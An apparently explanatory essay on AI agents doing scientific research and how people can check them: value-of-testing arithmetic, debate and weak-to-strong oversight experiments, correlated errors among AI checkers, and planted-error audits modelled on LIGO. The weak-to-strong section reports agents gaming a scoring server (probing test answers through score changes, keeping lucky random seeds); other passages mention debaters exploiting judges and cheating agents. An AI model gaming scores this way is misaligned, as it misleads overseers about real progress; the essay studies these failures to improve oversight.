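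Some biologists objected to calling the pattern a discovery. One argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the report for Anthropic, thought the finding deserved further study.

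The dispute over novelty began with Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects the statements on both sides. Mestre said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published the finding, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

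Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself.

Neither side's statements establish how Claude came to notice the pattern. To find out, Anthropic could let an outside auditor examine the training data and the complete session logs. The answer would help show who deserves credit and whether the agents can find such patterns unaided, but it would have little bearing on whether the repeats exist. If the Copenhagen team did find the repeats separately, that makes the pattern more credible but weakens the claim that it was new.

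The degree of autonomy also needs to be stated precisely. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction, but this describes only the search. In the later analysis, the scientists decided what to examine, and Claude wrote and ran the code. People did all the laboratory work. Estimating how often such a search succeeds would also require knowing what happened to the other 18 reports.

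### Spending a limited experimental budget

AI analysts can propose claims far faster than laboratories can test them. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for battery materials. A computer calculation takes hours and only estimates whether a material is stable, while trying to make the material can take months. Zitnik envisions scientists choosing the experiments while an AI system keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis.

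The choice depends on the cost of the test, the chance that the claim is true, and the harm if people use a false claim. It also depends on the benefit of a true claim and on what people would do without the test. If people will use the claim only if it passes, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate is worth

0.8pB − 0.05(1 − p)H − W,

where p is the chance that the claim is true, B the benefit of using it if it is true, and H the harm of using it if it is false. W is the expected result without the test. It is zero if nobody would use the claim, and pB − (1 − p)H if people would use it anyway. When neither outcome of the test would change what a sensible user does, the test is worth nothing.

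Here are some invented examples in thousands of dollars, with each laboratory test costing 50:

| Claim | p | B | H | Value of the test | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed one test on existing data, not yet in use | 46% | 500 | 1,000 | 157 | 3.1 |
| Already in use, with serious harm if false | 80% | 500 | 5,000 | 870 | 17.4 |
| Almost certain, with little harm if false | 95% | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
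| Long shot | 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The same long shot after passing on an independent dataset | 25% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 363 | 7.3 |

The claim already in use should be tested first, even though it is probably true, because a mistake would do so much harm. Testing the other two would not change whether they are worth using. The almost certain claim would still be 80% likely to be true after a failed test, which is enough to justify using it. Even a successful experiment would raise the unlikely claim's chance of being true only to 25%, and the expected harm of using it would still exceed the expected benefit.

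Long shots therefore need a cheap test first. If a check on independent data costs $2,000, a team can screen 100 long shots for $200,000. About six or seven will pass, and testing those in the laboratory costs roughly another $325,000. Testing all 100 in the laboratory would cost $5 million. But if the cheap check shares an artefact with the original data, as in the third row of the first table, passing it raises a long shot's chance of being true only from 2% to about 3%.

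The numbers for benefit and harm will usually be guesses, so a team should double and halve them to see whether the ranking changes. It should also keep part of the budget for repeating successful experiments. If a laboratory measures 100 equally good materials once each, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points, the material with the highest result will look about 5 points better than it is. Measuring that material again will usually show that the first result was too high.

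In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated laboratory at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The agents had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material. Each experiment gave a noisy reading, but the final score used the material's true quality and subtracted a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. When the agents could write their own code, those running on Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but they used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The better choice of agent depends on how much an experiment costs, so a team should give its agents that price, or a fixed limit, before they start.

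A team that tests only its highest-ranked claims never learns whether its estimates of p are right for the others. It can set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget to test claims drawn at random from the whole list. If 10% of the claims it had rated at 2% turn out to be true, the team has been rejecting good ideas and should change the ranking.

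## Replication as a model for overseeing AI that people cannot evaluate

Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. Nobody could observe it directly, but experiments and a new theory eventually convinced physicists that it does not exist. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, sees such progress as a guide for scalable oversight, which aims to get true answers from AI systems even when no person knows or can verify them. Scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody could verify at the start, so their practices may show how to do this.

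Hubinger names four such practices. Researchers test ideas against outcomes, review one another's work, and share what they learn after working on a problem in good faith for a long time. Markets also reward people for good ideas before the outcome is clear. Hubinger is sceptical of peer review because it led researchers in some fields to search for low p-values. He thinks most good science comes from people who care about the problem.

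That weakens the analogy, since nobody can assume that an AI system is acting in good faith. Replication may be the better practice to copy because it can expose an error even if the first researcher was careless or dishonest.

### What replication needs

Replication works best when the people repeating the work are independent of the original researchers and have access to their materials. They also need a reward for finding faults, and the result has to depend on the world rather than on someone's opinion. AI checkers meet these conditions to very different degrees.

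AI scientists do best on access to records of their work. Developers can store an AI scientist's full reasoning, intermediate data and code, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, whereas no laboratory records everything its staff think. But outsiders can use these records only if developers release them, and few do.

Human scientists build careers mainly on new results, but a developer could train a model to look for faults by rewarding it for each real one it finds. Someone has to decide which faults are real, and if the judge cannot tell, the model may learn to report faults that only sound convincing.

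Fields differ in how far their claims can be tested against outcomes. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by Carlsmith, separates research that tries to improve a clear metric, normal science that makes testable predictions, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Carlsmith considers humanity's record good for normal science and much weaker for conceptual work. Most claims about tumours or rainfall are normal science, so the replication analogy suits them better than it suits philosophical arguments.

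Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Copies of one model have the same weights, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Agents can already repeat some published work, but many copies of one agent don't provide the independent checks that as many laboratories would.

### People with an unreliable assistant

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment on whether people can get good answers from a model that is often wrong. The tasks were meant to be ones that specialists could do but that unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the time could not. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts under a time limit, and could chat with the model as they worked. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had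 done by themselves.

A person can catch some of the model's mistakes by asking again or noticing a contradiction, but this is closer to questioning a colleague than to replication because the person doesn't redo the work. The researchers could measure success only because the correct answers were known, and no specialist has the answer for a new link between a tissue pattern and a gene.

### Debate between models

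In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to look for faults in the other's case, which replication also requires.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers instead, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards).

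The evidence for debate is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The reported percentages suggest a group of 92 judges, so their true accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate judges also started ten points below the judges with an adviser, so they had more room to improve. The two groups ended about nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few people.

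Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss the case. In groups without diversity, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Collecting each checker's verdict before any discussion is therefore safer.

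A simpler arrangement uses one critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles whose solutions a computer can verify. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, judges given the critic's statements scored 7 to 16 points higher on a 100-point scale than judges given only the proposer's. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

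The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take its objection as evidence without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a critic that names an input on which a program fails gives the judge something to test. In a survival study, a critic that only calls the result implausible gives a person nothing specific to test, but if it names the 12 patients whose exclusion produces the result, the person can rerun the analysis with them included.

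Developers can also train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which this training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Debate and other scalable oversight protocols remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

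### Weak models supervising strong ones

People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves resemble a weak teacher with a strong student. Researchers imitate this with two models. The weaker one labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the stronger one learns from the labels. Ideally the student uses its own knowledge to correct the teacher's mistakes instead of copying them. The usual measure of success is

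performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)/(best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best possible accuracy is what the student reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the best possible student 80%, the student has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They didn't have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a score.

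Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human researchers.

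The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each question, which was usually correct.
- On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model, because some models were right more often.
- Some trained the student with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
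- Some changed their answer to a single test question, submitted again and inferred the correct answer from the change in score.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team disqualified the cases it detected. It may have missed others.

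The agents could submit as often as they liked, so their search adapted to the test data and the score of 0.97 is probably too high. Results on other tasks are better evidence. With some retuning, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in programming.

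The team also tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's training system, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. It raised the score by half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 therefore still needs to be tested at that scale.

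A later project borrowed more from scientific practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent had to describe its method before training, and the system froze the description so that the agent could not change it to fit the result. The researchers also kept a separate test for each fault that the agents could not access. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults.

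A monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly agents retraining the same model to get a better score by chance. But the agents were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have missed kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise as cheating.

The check for side effects also had a gap, because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points on a test of following instructions. For all ten faults, the selected models scored lower on that test but still passed. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse in ability but not smaller losses.

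### Errors that survive human review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026 by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI-generated research can mislead people even if no AI system is trying to. The paper concerns agents that study whether the next AI system is safe, but most of its argument also applies to agents that analyse tumours or climate.

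Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a model makes 80 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 74 of the 100 errors and miss 26. If training then eliminates the 80 that are easy to catch, reviewers find two errors and miss 18. Because the number of errors they find has fallen by 97%, reviewers may conclude that the model is almost faultless, even though the number they miss has fallen by only 31%.

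AI errors may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could infer from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Some arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. This had not happened in the weak-to-strong project, where Wen and colleagues could understand and verify the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect this to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to explain their work clearly.

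Finally, mistakes may be correlated. An agent might write ten papers that all suggest a new AI system is safe, but if they rest on the same false assumption, they can all be wrong, even if the agent carefully accounts for the uncertainty within each one. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods do not yet solve this. People can split a safety assessment into smaller questions, but some of these will still need difficult judgements, and nobody has a good method for recombining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

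In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, as it did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI cannot rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This objection is less serious for a claim about tumours that a laboratory can test first, but more serious when people act on a claim before testing it, as the WHO did when it paused its hydroxychloroquine trial because of a paper whose data nobody could verify.

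People who know that AI reports contain hidden errors can trust them less, which may lead to slow progress instead of false confidence. But to decide how much to discount a report, they need to know how many errors the checkers miss.

### Five checkers with one blind spot

Suppose five checkers examine a set of reports and each misses 30% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose that 10% of the errors lie in a blind spot that all five share. Each checker still misses 30% in total, so it misses two-ninths of the errors outside the blind spot. All five then miss

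10% + 90% × (2/9)⁵ ≈ 10.05%.

| Number of checkers | All miss the error, independent mistakes | All miss the error, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

With the blind spot, five checkers miss about 40 times as many errors as they would if their mistakes were independent, and adding five more makes almost no difference. Yet the correlation between any two checkers' mistakes is only 0.26, so a modest correlation doesn't rule out a serious problem.

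Correlations of this size are common among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine votes worth about

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. However many such models vote, they can't be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

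Human annotators also share errors, but less than the models do. The same calculation for humans gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Other tests show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 numerical estimates from different small models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, but faulty questions or a faulty answer key would also make their errors look correlated.

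These experiments used short questions, not scientific datasets. A team that relies on several AI checkers should measure how often the checkers fail together on the kind of material it works with.

### Checkers that fail differently

Using models from different developers somewhat reduces the correlation between their errors. *CrossAudit* (2026) proposes having one company's model audit research done by another company's model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two models that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even so, ten models were equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

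Lowering the correlation between models' errors can do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 openly available models, read their verdicts from their internal activity, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. Choosing partners from different model families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way.

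The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If both checkers have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong in

p² + r × p(1 − p)

of cases. At an error rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.26, that is 14.5%. Removing the correlation completely would lower it to 9%. Leaving the correlation alone and reducing each error rate to 20% would lower it to 8.2%. With two checkers, a more accurate one can therefore be worth more than a more independent one. With five or more, the shared blind spot matters most.

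Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A checker asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. When applied to the models' written verdicts, this check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

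Different data and physical tests offer more independence than different models, because a laboratory result does not depend on the text a model learned from. Suppose an experiment misses 20% of errors, whether or not they lie in the checkers' blind spot. Adding it to the five checkers would reduce the share of missed errors from about 10% to 2%. Someone still has to design and interpret the experiment correctly, and Falck and colleagues argue that people should keep the skills to replicate research and inspect what agents have done.

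### LIGO's fake gravitational wave

Another reply is to measure the miss rate by planting errors. Physicists used a similar test in 2010, before anyone had directly detected gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding stars and black holes produce. LIGO's two detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy were searching for these waves. According to LIGO's account of the test, the analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. The record of any fake signals stayed in an envelope until the analysis was complete.

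A strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010. To find out whether noise could explain it, the analysts built a null model by shifting one detector's data by at least five seconds relative to the other's. A gravitational wave takes far less time than that to travel between the detectors, so any match in the shifted data had to be accidental. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration, 2011) presents the calculation.

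The analysts tried every such shift on four months of data, which simulated about 200,000 years of observation. They found five accidental matches at least as strong as the signal, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they multiplied the rate by six and got about one false alarm every 7,000 years.

They also checked seismometers, microphones and other sensors, and ruled out a burst of noise that had occurred nine seconds earlier. Then they wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that colleagues had faked the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors.

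The exercise tested the whole process, including the scientists' judgement, under conditions they had to treat as real. It also uncovered two mistakes in the fake signal, which shows that people who plant errors need to check their own answer key. The injection team had used an outdated model of the wave and reversed a sign at one detector. As a result, the analysts had mistaken a black hole and a neutron star for two black holes and located them in the wrong part of the sky.

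A single success is weak evidence of how often a search works. To measure that, the physicists used software to add many simulated signals to the data and counted how many the search found at different distances.

A team can test AI checkers the same way. People who take no part in the checking could plant errors in copies of real projects, for example by swapping two patients' RNA profiles, changing a unit or letting test data into training. They would keep a sealed list of the errors so that they could remove every one afterwards. If the checkers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 33%.

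If checkers find 80% of the planted errors and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors in total (12/0.8), of which they missed three. But this estimate is reliable only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the checkers catch only 40% of real errors, there were about 30, and they missed 18.

Planting errors can also reveal a blind spot that checkers share. Suppose five checkers each miss 30% of 200 planted errors. If their mistakes were independent, fewer than one of the 200 errors, on average, would be missed by all five. If all five miss the same 20, they share a blind spot covering about 10% of the errors, and the team can examine what those 20 have in common.

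Bowkis and colleagues propose having one group use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another group, with AI help, tries to find them. Language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so if the same model plants the errors and checks for them, it might recognise the planted text. It might also miss the same kinds of errors in both roles. Human experts should therefore plant some of the errors.

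### Errors nobody has imagined

Planted errors measure how well checkers find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In LIGO's search, for example, the analysts compared the data with predicted signals from objects that do not spin. When they added simulated signals from colliding black holes that spin, the search recovered these less well, and the resulting upper limits on how often such collisions occur were about 16% higher. They found this weakness because they knew that black holes spin. They could not have simulated a signal from a source that no one had imagined.

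Suppose 90% of the errors in AI reports are of familiar kinds, and checkers miss 5% of these. The other 10% are of a kind nobody has imagined, and checkers miss all of them. Planted errors can only be of the familiar kinds, so they would indicate a miss rate of 5%, when the true rate is 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 10%). Planting more of them would make the 5% estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

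In the tumour-microbe study, normalisation turned rows of zeros into values that indicated cancer type. Someone planting errors in 2020 to test checkers might have swapped labels or contaminated samples, but probably wouldn't have thought of this error. Checkers could therefore have found every planted error and still approved the study.

Real errors from past papers can broaden the test. A team could use papers whose errors were discovered only after the checkers' training data ended, so that the models cannot rely on memory. Some of these errors are of kinds that the original researchers and reviewers had not imagined. But someone eventually found all of them, so they are probably easier to detect than errors that remain hidden.

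A team can plant errors to compare checkers and find their weak points, but it can only plant errors that someone has imagined. Testing a claim on independent data can expose other errors too. To estimate how many false claims get past the checkers, the team should therefore choose some approved claims at random and test them on new data or in experiments.
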